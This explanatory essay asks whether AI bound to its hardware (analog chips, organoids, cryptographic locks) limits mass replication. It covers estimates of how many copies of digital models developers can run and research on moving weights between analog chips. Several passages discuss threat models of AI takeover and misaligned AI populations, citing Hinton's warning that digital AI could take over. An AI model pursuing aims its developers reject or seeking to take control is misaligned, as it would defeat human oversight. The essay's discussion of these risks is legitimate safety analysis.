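# Instance counts and the limit on mass replication of hardware-bound AI

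## What does it mean for an AI to be bound to its hardware?

A hardware-bound AI is one whose learned abilities work only on the physical device that learned or holds them. Nearly all AI in use today is copyable AI, whose abilities are stored in a file of numbers that anyone with suitable computers can run in one place or in a thousand. The difference matters because several worries about advanced AI involve huge populations of systems. These include how fast artificial researchers could advance the technology, how many jobs artificial workers could take, and how anyone would control systems with aims that nobody intended. If engineers had to build and teach each AI separately, those populations might be smaller or slower to appear.

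A railway company's chatbot that answers questions about tickets runs on a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units. Each connection in the network carries a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the network behaves. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. When training ends, the company saves the weights. Running the trained network is called inference. When a passenger types a question, the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer. Ten thousand passengers may be typing at once, and each conversation is a separate instance, a running process of the trained model with its own task and context. One instance might deal with a lost season ticket while another deals with a refund, but all of them use the weights from the same training run. If one data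 centre burns down, the company can load the saved weights in another.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave hardware-bound computing the name "mortal computation" in 2022. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his original definition, which says that the weights such a system learns are useful only on the particular hardware that learned them, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, restate the idea more broadly. They hold that the software can't be separated from the hardware at all, and that when the device fails, its knowledge, behaviour and quirks are lost, much as they are when an animal dies.

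In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says that people designed digital computers to follow a programmer's instructions exactly. This takes precise fabrication and a lot of energy, but it lets the same model run on physically different machines. He argues that a computer that learns what to do may not need this exactness. It could run on very low-power analog parts and exploit the odd properties of its own hardware.

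The oddities matter because of how analog arithmetic works. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A digital chip does this by switching transistors fully on or off, so small differences between transistors do not affect the result. An analog chip can store a weight as a conductance, the ease with which a component passes current. A voltage $V_i$ across a component of conductance $G_i$ produces a current $G_iV_i$, and when the wires are joined, the currents add up to $\sum_i G_iV_i$. This takes very little energy, but no two components are exactly alike. One set to 1.00 might act like 1.07 on one chip and like 0.94 on another (invented figures), and a network has millions of them. If the network is trained on the chip itself, training compensates for these errors by finding weights that work with that chip's faults. The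 same settings compute something else on another chip because its faults are different.

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) treats this variability as an unavoidable drawback of using the hardware's own physics to compute. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) adds that writing weights into analog components is imperfect and that the weights may drift afterwards, so a network trained in software loses accuracy when engineers transfer it to analog hardware. How firmly the network is bound to its hardware depends on how much accuracy it loses and whether anyone can recover it.

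Learning in place also needs a suitable learning rule. The standard one, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much each weight contributed. For that it needs an accurate description of what every unit does, and an analog chip full of unknown quirks does not come with one. Hinton's 2022 proposal, the forward-forward algorithm, drops the backward calculation. Ororbia and Mali (2023), in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, explain the rule and extend it. Each layer of the network has a "goodness", the sum of its units' squared activities, $\sum_i z_i^2$. A formula turns the goodness into a probability that the input is genuine:

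$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_i z_i^2-\theta\right)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed threshold. Training raises the goodness on real examples and lowers it on false ones, such as a picture of a 7 with the label 3. The chip then needs no separate circuitry to carry errors backwards.

Ororbia and Mali's network misread 1.34% of the test images in a standard set of handwritten digits, against 1.30% for a network trained with backpropagation. That is a respectable result on an easy problem. The networks had two hidden layers of 2,000 units each and ran as simulations, so their weights could be copied like any others. Ororbia and Mali write that the method still needs reworking before it suits analog chips, and they leave open how it would scale. A computation is mortal because of the device it runs on, and a learning rule like this one would only provide a way to train such a device.

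Ororbia and Mali acknowledge that a program of this sort "can no longer be naturally copied to millions of computers/devices". In return, they hope to run networks with trillions of connections on a few watts. Part of the saving comes from computing where the weights are stored, which avoids moving them between a processor and off-chip memory. Ororbia and Friston point out that moving data this way takes nearly 100 times the power of the arithmetic on those data. Hinton told Joshua Rothman, for a *New Yorker* profile of November 2023 that Scanlan annotated for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard, that power use would fall from a megawatt to thirty watts (a factor of about 33,000), but each AI "would have to go to school". He was describing what he had hoped to achieve with chips he tried to develop at Google.

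Kleiner finds that mortal computation can so far be defined only by what it is not. A computation is immortal if someone can assemble it by chaining and combining operations from a fixed reference set, and mortal otherwise. For an ordinary processor, the reference set is its instruction set, the list of operations that every chip of that type carries out alike despite physical differences between chips. Kleiner also notes that Hinton's text allows two readings. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer fully knows. On the ontic reading, it uses properties of the hardware that go beyond what any ordinary (Turing) computation involves. If the epistemic reading is right, someone who measured the device closely enough could in principle replicate the computation by writing it down and running it elsewhere. Only the ontic reading suggests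 a barrier that no measurement removes, and uneven conductances don't seem to require such a barrier.

### Pooled learning and sheer numbers

Hinton's worry about digital AI begins with copying, but it runs through learning. He was already making the argument in a lecture of 25 May 2023, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge summarised on its page, CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Many copies of one model can each study different data and then average their weight changes. Write the shared weights as $w$ and the change that copy $i$ computes from its own data as $\Delta w_i$. After one round, each of the $N$ copies holds

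$$w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta w_i$$

and so benefits from what all the others saw. The averaging makes sense only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Two analog devices with different quirks have no such correspondence. The older can pass its knowledge on only through distillation, in which the younger learns to imitate its outputs, and Hinton calls that kind of education "slow and painful".

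He has kept to this view. In June 2025, in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he again said that digital systems have two advantages over people, immortality and sharing between copies. He described this sharing as "millions of times more efficient" than human exchange of information, a round figure with no derivation. A month later, an interviewer asked him how AI might wipe people out. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he began by raising the question of whether digital intelligence is simply the better form, since one can make many copies of the same network and train each separately.

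In the profile that Scanlan annotated, Hinton said that people should worry about digital AI "taking over from biological intelligence" because it is both immortal and replicable. One might infer that analog AI, which lacks both properties, would be less dangerous, but this inference depends at least as much on pooled learning as on the number of instances. Hinton's practical proposals do not depend on the kind of chip. He names how to ensure that digital intelligences never want to take control as the most urgent research question. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported that by August 2025 he was urging companies to give their models "maternal instincts".

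The number of copies of an AI can vary independently of whether they pool what they learn. A company could run a million copies with frozen weights that never exchange anything, which would give it an enormous workforce with no shared learning. A laboratory could run ten copies that average their weight changes every minute, and they would learn quickly without growing in number. An argument about population size therefore needs its own premises and can't rest on Hinton's conclusion alone.

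### The argument from numbers

The two starting points of the following reconstruction are Hinton's, but the inferences from them about population size and its consequences go beyond what he argues in the lectures and the profile.

1. Copying a digital model is nearly free. Once the weights exist, another instance costs only the computing power to run it. How much that "only" hides depends on how many copies of one digital model can run at once.
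2. Engineers must build and train hardware-bound minds one by one. This fails if they can copy what one device has learned to another. It also miscounts if one device can do the work of several minds.
3. Hardware-bound minds are therefore fewer, and their number grows more slowly. The limit is a device cap, set by how many devices people could build, train and keep working.
4. A device cap would therefore slow an AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), reduce the displacement of human workers, and keep any misaligned population small, "misaligned" meaning that the systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and would reject.

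The last step combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Having fewer artificial researchers might slow a takeoff without protecting wages. A small misaligned population might still do great harm. Even if all three claims are true of a world with only hardware-bound AI, they don't establish what a limit on replication would achieve where copyable AI also exists.

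Hardware-bound AIs might not be fewer just because each must acquire its knowledge separately. People also learn one brain at a time, and there are more than eight billion of them. Rothman makes a related point in his profile, that a brain can run on oatmeal, so the world can support billions of brains. By Hinton's rough figures, the megawatt that powers one digital system would power about 33,000 devices at thirty watts each. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since a megawatt of digital hardware may well run many instances. Still, the low power use that makes binding attractive also raises the possible population. If factories could make the devices cheaply, hardware-bound minds might in time outnumber digital ones on the same electricity.

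The argument seems stronger as a claim about growth. A developer with a finished digital model can go from one instance to as many as its computers will hold in the time it takes to load a file. If engineers cannot transfer what a device has learned, a hardware-bound population can grow only as fast as developers can build new devices and train each one.

### Four ways of being bound

"Hardware-bound" is a wider term than "mortal". Hinton had physical variation in mind, but an AI can be stuck on its device for other reasons, and how well the argument from numbers holds depends on the reason.

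Physical variation, such as uneven conductances, can bind an AI to its chip. Every chip has its own faults, and the weights learned on it fit those faults. Engineers must therefore train each device as well as build it, which is a premise of the argument for a limit on mass replication. The binding weakens as factories make chips more alike, because a network then loses less performance when it is moved to another chip.

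An AI can also be bound to its hardware by manufacture. A maker could fix the weights permanently into the structure of a chip, as a pressing plant fixes music into a vinyl record. The chip's owner could not load its abilities onto another machine, but the factory keeps the master copy and can make thousands of identical chips without training each one. Their number then depends on production capacity rather than training time, so half of the second premise does not hold.

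Living tissue probably binds an AI to its hardware most firmly. Ororbia and Friston include organoids, small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory, among the systems that a theory of mortal computation might help people build. Such tissue stores what it learns in the connections between living cells, which no one can load from a file. The tissue also has to be grown and fed, and it eventually dies. Of the four kinds, this one is closest to the human case, including in how slowly it has to be taught.

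A cryptographic lock can bind ordinary digital AI to its hardware. The developer encrypts the weights so that only a key inside one particular chip can unlock them, which makes a stolen copy of the file unusable. The computation remains immortal in Kleiner's terms, and the developer, who can keep an unencrypted original or issue more keys, can still start as many instances as there are chips to run them. The lock restricts who can replicate the model, but it caps the number of instances only while the keys stay secret and the developer issues no more.

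## How many copies of one digital model can run at once?

A developer can run as many copies of a digital model as its chips have room for. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had room for about 7 million human-equivalent workers, each producing as much as one person does in a working day on tasks the AI can do. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mostly because nobody knows quite how to convert a model's output into human work, which is harder than counting the chips.

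Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, a computer performs about two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. Engineers call these operations FLOP, for floating-point operations, and give a computer's speed in FLOP per second. The number of workers is then

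$$N=\frac{C}{c\times r}$$

where $C$ is the inference compute (the computing power available for running the model, in FLOP per second), $c$ is the FLOP needed per token, and $r$ is the number of tokens per second that counts as one worker's pace.

Suppose the railway company's chatbot has 10 billion weights, so each token takes 20 billion FLOP. A bank of chips that performs $2\times10^{15}$ FLOP per second (an invented figure) can produce 100,000 tokens a second. If each answer appears at ten tokens a second, the bank can serve all 10,000 passengers who are typing at once. With a model ten times the size, the same chips would serve 1,000.

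The machinery determines $C$ and $c$, but $r$ is a choice. If ten tokens a second is taken as a human pace, an instance running at a hundred counts as ten workers, though whether it is one AI or ten is a separate question.

### The count on the first day

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of this kind for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed that the training run took about $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP over 115 days. The chips must therefore have averaged

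$$\frac{3\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{115\times86{,}400\ \text{seconds}}\approx3\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred about 500 billion weights from a rule of thumb for matching a model's size to its training data. A model that size uses $10^{12}$ FLOP per token, so the training chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 300,000 workers at once if each produces ten tokens a second. GPT-4 is long out of date, but estimates for much later systems follow the same steps.

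Davidson started from the training run because a developer must assemble the chips for a large model before training it. When training ends, those chips are free to run copies of the finished model. An outsider who knows only the size and length of the training run can therefore work out the minimum number of copies the developer could run on the first day, whatever other chips it has.

The same reasoning explains why the counts grow as models do. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token of training data, against 2 for generating a token afterwards. If a model with $W$ weights trains on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds, its chips run at $6WD/T$ FLOP per second and can later generate

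$$\frac{6WD/T}{2W}=\frac{3D}{T}$$

tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out, which leaves the amount of training data and the length of the run. Davidson supposed that each new generation would have ten times the weights and ten times the data. The number of copies would then rise tenfold each time, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

His estimate of 300,000 could be too high or too low. Generating text usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, which lowers the count. Assuming a slower human pace raises it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put a person's inner monologue at about 100 tokens a minute, and at that pace the same chips do the work of 1.8 million people. The copies also run around the clock, so 300,000 of them fill 900,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

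In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He supposes that it arrives around 2036, takes $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and needs $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run it for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years, which he describes as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number that could run at once depends on the speed of the chips used for training. If they took a year to train the system, they could run about 300 million copies at a time, and if they took 100 days, more than a billion.

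Karnofsky's AI takes ten times as much compute to run as Davidson's GPT-4 worker. His total number of copies is still larger because he assumes a training run about 33,000 times as big, and therefore far more chips.

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that developers might soon run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards run them at ten times human speed or more. He assumed that the cost of a token would stay roughly flat as models improved, since GPT-4 by then cost its users less than GPT-3 had at its release. In the formula, $c$ stays constant while $C$ grows, so a hundredfold increase in computing power allows a hundred times as many copies, compared with only ten times as many under Davidson's assumptions.

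In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the computers used to train a powerful future model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He notes that this fits the size of the clusters projected for about 2027. At those speeds, every million instances would do the work of 10 to 100 million people, though Amodei acknowledges that they would do less if they had to wait for laboratory equipment or other software.

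Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises the objection to all such counts that a developer that uses its training chips to run copies has nowhere to train its next model. The magazine's very rough guess is that a laboratory uses about 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. The objection is a good reason not to assume that every possible copy would be a researcher working for the developer. But it barely lowers the number that can run, because the chips that serve customers also run copies. On these figures, a developer that replaced the old model with the new one on those chips would have twice the capacity of its training chips without interrupting training.

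### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate starts from the chips OpenAI had in use, which Epoch put at the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. About 44% of that capacity, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, was running models. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed when they generate text, so Epoch assumed these ran at 5 to 30% of it and estimated that they performed about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day.

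OpenAI's leading model was then GPT-5. It probably used 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, which means 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token, and allowing for the other uncertainties, gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The researchers checked this estimate against usage. ChatGPT was probably handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter for customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so the OpenAI figure is at least believable.

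Estimating how many workers those tokens equal is much harder. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens equal a day's thinking by 80 million people.

But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work, so Epoch AI also used results from METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be enough for a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

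Combining both conversions gave the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so it seems to depend more on those tasks than on the thinking-speed conversion. METR's tasks all involve software, and the conversion rate varies with the type of work. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed conversion would assign to a person doing the same work.

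Some earlier forecasts skipped tokens and divided computing power by an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, often $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. For OpenAI in October 2025 that gives

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15}\times86{,}400}\approx100{,}000$$

workers, about 70 times fewer than the median. (Epoch AI's text puts the gap at 500 times, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) Part of the difference is that this method counts brains running day and night. Counting eight-hour shifts instead raises the result to about 350,000. The rest comes from assuming that a model must compute as much as a brain to do a brain's work. On the median estimate, GPT-5 gets through a person's working day with about a twentieth of that computation, if the task is one it can do at all.

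The number of workers differs from the number of running instances. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, about 70 times the rate Davidson calculated for GPT-4's training chips. Assuming each instance writes 50 tokens a second, about 4.4 million would be running at any moment.

### Later chip counts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.743 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.251 to 2.185 million. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and running models, so about 870,000 H100-equivalents were running models, 1.8 times the figure in the October estimate. If the rest of that estimate stays the same, the median rises to about 13 million workers, and the interval runs from about 700,000 to more than 500 million.

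The same calculation works for larger groups of chips. The September figures also cover Google DeepMind (1.583 million H100-equivalents), Anthropic (1.190 million), Meta Superintelligence Labs (996,000) and SpaceXAI (615,000). Including OpenAI, the total is 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Only the first row below is a published estimate of workers. The others are 7 million multiplied by the number of H100-equivalents and divided by 480,000.

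| Chips running the model | H100-equivalents | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chips, October 2025 estimate | 480,000 | 7 million |
| Half of OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million |
| All of OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 25 million |
| Half the capacity of all five developers, end of 2025 | 3.1 million | 45 million |
| Every AI chip in operation, end of 2025 | 16 million | 230 million |

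The calculation assumes GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, and they may need more or fewer FLOP for the same job. The last row is an upper limit, because much of the world's AI hardware picks advertisements, recommends videos or runs other kinds of model, and no developer could take over all of it. Even 230 million workers would be less than 5% of the world's working-age population.

These totals are growing quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would let half of OpenAI's capacity run around 50 million GPT-5-level workers by the end of the year.

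### More thinking, fewer copies

The estimates so far assume that a worker needs a fixed amount of compute once the model exists. But developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer, writing out many pages of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) calculated in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips that trained the model can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. In the formula, one worker's output then takes 100 times as many tokens, so $r$ is 100 times larger.

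By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times more inference improves a model about as much as 25 times more training. Using that much more inference for each copy would leave a developer able to run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. On Davidson's assumptions, a training run 25 times as large uses 25 times the chips to train a model with five times the weights on five times the data, and those chips could then run five times as many copies as before. This illustration combines two rough rules, but larger training runs clearly allow more copies than extra inference does.

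The number of copies also depends on the work. A developer might use 1,000 times the usual amount of computing power on a deep mathematical problem and nothing extra on a question that a model can answer at once. The same building could then run a million copies doing clerical work or a thousand doing mathematics. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, so their owners could not immediately use the profits to rent chips for more copies.

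His argument applies when the extra inference happens each time someone uses the model. Developers can instead do it during training. They let a model reason at length, then train a new model to reach the same conclusions directly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It played thousands of games against itself, searching many moves ahead, and training adjusted its network to predict the moves the search had favoured. Where this kind of distillation works, the long reasoning is needed only during training, and each copy still takes little compute to run.

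Ryan Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, applied similar reasoning to the first AIs that match top human experts. He supposed that they would cost ten times as much as the experts, and that a leading developer would have 15 million dollars' worth of computing power an hour. Taking 300 dollars an hour for a human expert, and four hours of AI time for each hour that a person works (since machines don't go home), he got

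$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{300}\times\frac{1}{10}\times4=20{,}000$$

human equivalents, where the earlier estimates had tens or hundreds of millions. The 15 million dollars came from OpenAI's spending of about 5 billion dollars a year, tripled each year for three years. Spending has kept to that path so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is 5.7 million dollars an hour.

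The shortage might not last. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4, was perhaps as capable overall and cost about a hundredth as much. At that rate of improvement, around 20 times a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million in about 16 months. At 50 times a year, it would take 12. In the comments on his post, he guessed that the shortage might last three months or less, which would require even faster progress, though he expects AI to be speeding up AI research by then. A developer might also choose not to run any of the compute-heavy experts if the same chips could do more good work running a larger number of instances that each need less compute.

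### Capacity and use

A company that can run millions of instances may use far fewer on its own projects. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's September report for Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform as the company's most-used one, so the count leaves out agents on any other internal platform and every copy of Claude working for a customer.

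By the arithmetic in the table, half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 could have done the work of about 8.7 million people. Thirty thousand agents is about a third of 1% of that. The comparison is loose, because an agent may do more or less than one person's work and Anthropic's capacity had grown by August. The agents made more than a billion monitored decisions that month, about one every 80 seconds for each agent running. They probably spent some of that time waiting for tests and other programs to finish, which uses very little computing power.

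It is still a large workforce by human standards. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories at roughly 10,000 people in October 2025, not all researchers.

Most of Anthropic's remaining capacity was presumably serving customers, running experiments and training new models. An extra agent has to be worth more than the other uses of its chips. Hardware limits how many copies a developer can run, but the developer's other uses for it usually keep the number on any one project well below that limit.

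### The chip limit

The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. Only the number of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) assigned to this artificial Pichai would limit how much he could supervise. That limit is real because somebody has to make, house and power the chips.

Developers also cannot raise the limit on copies at will. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. After that, their growth will depend on new production. Companies were already on course to spend close to a trillion dollars a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026. To keep the leading developers' computing power growing fourfold each year, that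 spending would have to more than double annually, even as chips improve.

A shortage of chips would hold back both digital and hardware-bound AI. But unlike a hardware-bound model, a digital model can start running within minutes on any free chips of a suitable type, provided enough of them work together to hold its weights in memory. A developer that finishes a better model can therefore replace every old instance and keep all the hardware.

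In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that belonged to its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) and held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic could fill it with copies of Claude, enough for about 4.4 million workers by the arithmetic above, without retraining the model. If each chip had been bound to what it had learned for xAI, Anthropic would have been renting xAI's AIs instead of hardware that could run Claude.

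## Can what one device has learned be copied to another?

Engineers can load a trained network from a digital file into one analog chip after another, but every copy behaves slightly differently and most lose some accuracy. If a chip did its own learning, there may be no file to load, so engineers must first extract what it learned. The device cap holds if copying takes nearly as much work as training each chip from scratch, but if it takes a small fraction of that work, only the supply of chips limits the population.

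### Errors in a crossbar

Many analog AI chips keep their weights in a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small electrical component at each crossing. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (Trejo Pizzo, 2025) describes a chip that exists only as a design, in which the grid multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step. The inputs go in as voltages on the horizontal wires. The current at each crossing is the voltage times the component's conductance, and each vertical wire adds up the currents from its crossings. A converter at the end of the wire turns the total back into a digital number.

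Suppose one vertical wire has three components, with conductances of 10, 20 and 30 microsiemens (µS), and the inputs are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 volts. The output in microamps (µA) is

$$10\times0.2+20\times0.1+30\times0.1=7$$

An engineer now writes the same three weights into a second chip, where the first component lands 10% too high, the second 5% too low and the third 8% too high. The same inputs give

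$$11\times0.2+19\times0.1+32.4\times0.1=7.34$$

which is about 5% off. The errors have partly cancelled, but this helps less than it seems to. Networks need negative weights, and a conductance can't be negative, so designers use two components for each weight and subtract one current from the other. If the matching wire carries 6 µA, the correct output is 1 µA. The second chip gives 1.34 µA, a third too high, even if its matching wire is perfect. Longer wires don't cure this. When positive and negative terms are mixed, the total and its error both grow roughly with the square root of the number of components, so their ratio stays about the same.

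The next layer of the network takes these outputs as its inputs and adds more errors. Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* that errors in the same direction compound as a network gets deeper. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, passes its signals through 32 blocks of layers.

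*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a further problem for language models. Most of these models write one token at a time and do not revise earlier tokens. If a small error in the weights changes a token from "water" to "wine", the model generates every later token from text that contains "wine".

### Loading a chip from a digital master

Developers usually train a network for an analog chip on digital computers, then write the weights to the chip using program-and-verify. The control circuit sends a voltage pulse that slightly adjusts a component's conductance, reads the result, and sends another pulse if the value is still off. The developer keeps the digital file and can load it onto any number of chips. Some of the work differs from chip to chip. In the system Feng and colleagues used, software also moves weights from faulty columns to spare ones and records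 where each weight went.

Program-and-verify is not enough, because components behave differently together than they do alone. A chip can hold every weight exactly and still compute sums incorrectly. Filippeschi and colleagues tested this on a real array of 16 by 16 memory cells. They measured pairs of weights separately and then with both inputs switched on, and the combined current was less than the sum of the separate readings. The shortfall was largest where the two input wires were closest, because activity on one wire disturbs the cells beside it. A large total current also lowers the voltage across all the cells on the shared output wire.

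Feng and colleagues measured how such errors affect working language models. They spread each model over a cluster of 16 analog chips that store weights in flash memory, and compared its results with those of a purely digital run. The analog chips performed only the large multiplications, and digital processors did everything else. The weight errors had a standard deviation of about 15% of each weight. In the results below, loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and accuracy is the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

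| Model | Measure | Digital | Analog chips | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights, one token at a time | Loss | 3.412 | 3.451 | 1.1% worse |
| 45 million weights, diffusion | Loss | 3.465 | 3.494 | 0.8% worse |
| 125 million weights, one token at a time | Loss | 3.183 | 3.207 | 0.8% worse |
| 125 million weights, diffusion | Loss | 3.236 | 3.242 | 0.2% worse |
| Llama 3 8B, one token at a time | Accuracy | 0.748 | 0.512 | 31.6% worse |
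| LLaDA 8B, diffusion | Accuracy | 0.702 | 0.628 | 10.5% worse |

A diffusion language model starts with a blanked-out answer and fills it in over many rounds. It settles its highest-confidence tokens first, so a choice such as "water or wine" can stay open until the surrounding words make it clear. Feng and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds helped merely by averaging out the errors. In a simulation, they drew new random errors for each round, which would have made averaging easier, and found no consistent benefit. The timing of each choice mattered more. When they forced a small model to commit to a token in round 8 instead of round 0, a measure of how far the rest of the text then went astray fell from 0.835 to 0.265. They don't claim that timing is the only cause.

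The large models lost much more than the small ones, but the comparison is uneven because predicting the next token is more forgiving than getting a whole calculation right. A loss of nearly a third on school mathematics would matter to anyone hoping to mass-produce skilled AI workers. But LLaDA's result shows that a developer can recover much of the loss by choosing a different kind of model, without doing anything special for each chip. The 16 chips held one model between them, so the experiment tested loading from a master copy rather than copying from one trained chip to another.

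### Correcting the copies

Some of a chip's errors come from its design and are the same on every chip of that type. When Filippeschi and colleagues simulated their circuit from its layout, without random differences between components, they got the same pattern of shortfalls as on the real chip, though with less spread. They included these effects in the calculations used for training, so that the resulting weights gave the right answers despite them. This restored three image-recognition networks to the accuracy of their ideal software versions. The largest network sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, and only the smallest network would fit on the chip they had made. A developer has to retrain this way only once per design, and the same weights then suit the whole production run.

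To handle random differences between chips, a developer can instead add random errors to the weights during training, drawing new ones at every step. Training then favours weights that still work when each is slightly off. Because these weights aren't fitted to any one chip's faults, the same file can serve many chips. The figures from the flash cluster suggest how much tolerance such training would have to add. Feng and colleagues provisionally estimate that Llama 3 8B stays within 2% of its digital performance only if weight errors are below about 3%. For LLaDA the limit is 9%, and the weight errors on the chips were 15%.

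If one file doesn't suit every chip, the developer can load it and then continue training on each chip. Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning*, simulated this at IBM with an image-recognition network of 26.6 million weights. They trained it digitally on ten classes of pictures, added random errors to every weight to represent an imperfect transfer, and then trained it on the simulated analog device to recognise two or five new classes. The transferred network did better than one trained on the device from scratch, so the weights had carried over useful knowledge. It was about 2% less accurate than a network that had stayed digital throughout. Both tasks were easy, and transfer errors made little difference up to about 15% for two classes and 10% for the harder five-class task.

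Training on an analog device is awkward because pulses that raise a component's conductance and pulses that lower it have unequal effects. Even random adjustments that should average to zero push the component towards some other value. The training method that Fagbohungbe and colleagues tested compares each component with a stored reference and repeatedly reverses the sign of the signal, so that an error in the reference cancels out over time.

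Retraining all the weights on every chip would be expensive for a large language model. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, instead kept the loaded weights fixed and trained small additions to them, known as low-rank adapters. If $W$ is a table of loaded weights and $x$ the input, the layer computes

$$y=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin tables of new weights, $r$ is their narrow dimension and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=8$, the adapter has 65,536 weights where the original has 16.8 million, a ratio of 1 to 256.

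In simulations, an adapted Llama 3 8B answered general-knowledge questions and was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely its words matched the correct answers. Trained with a standard method, it scored about 48 when inputs and outputs were free of error and 31.5 with realistic input errors. Much of the drop came from a few inputs that are always far larger than the others. The converter's range has to cover them, which leaves only coarse steps for the rest. Li and colleagues shrank these inputs and enlarged the matching fixed weights to compensate. In the adapters, they sent the eight largest inputs through a separate path. These changes raised the score to 43.9.

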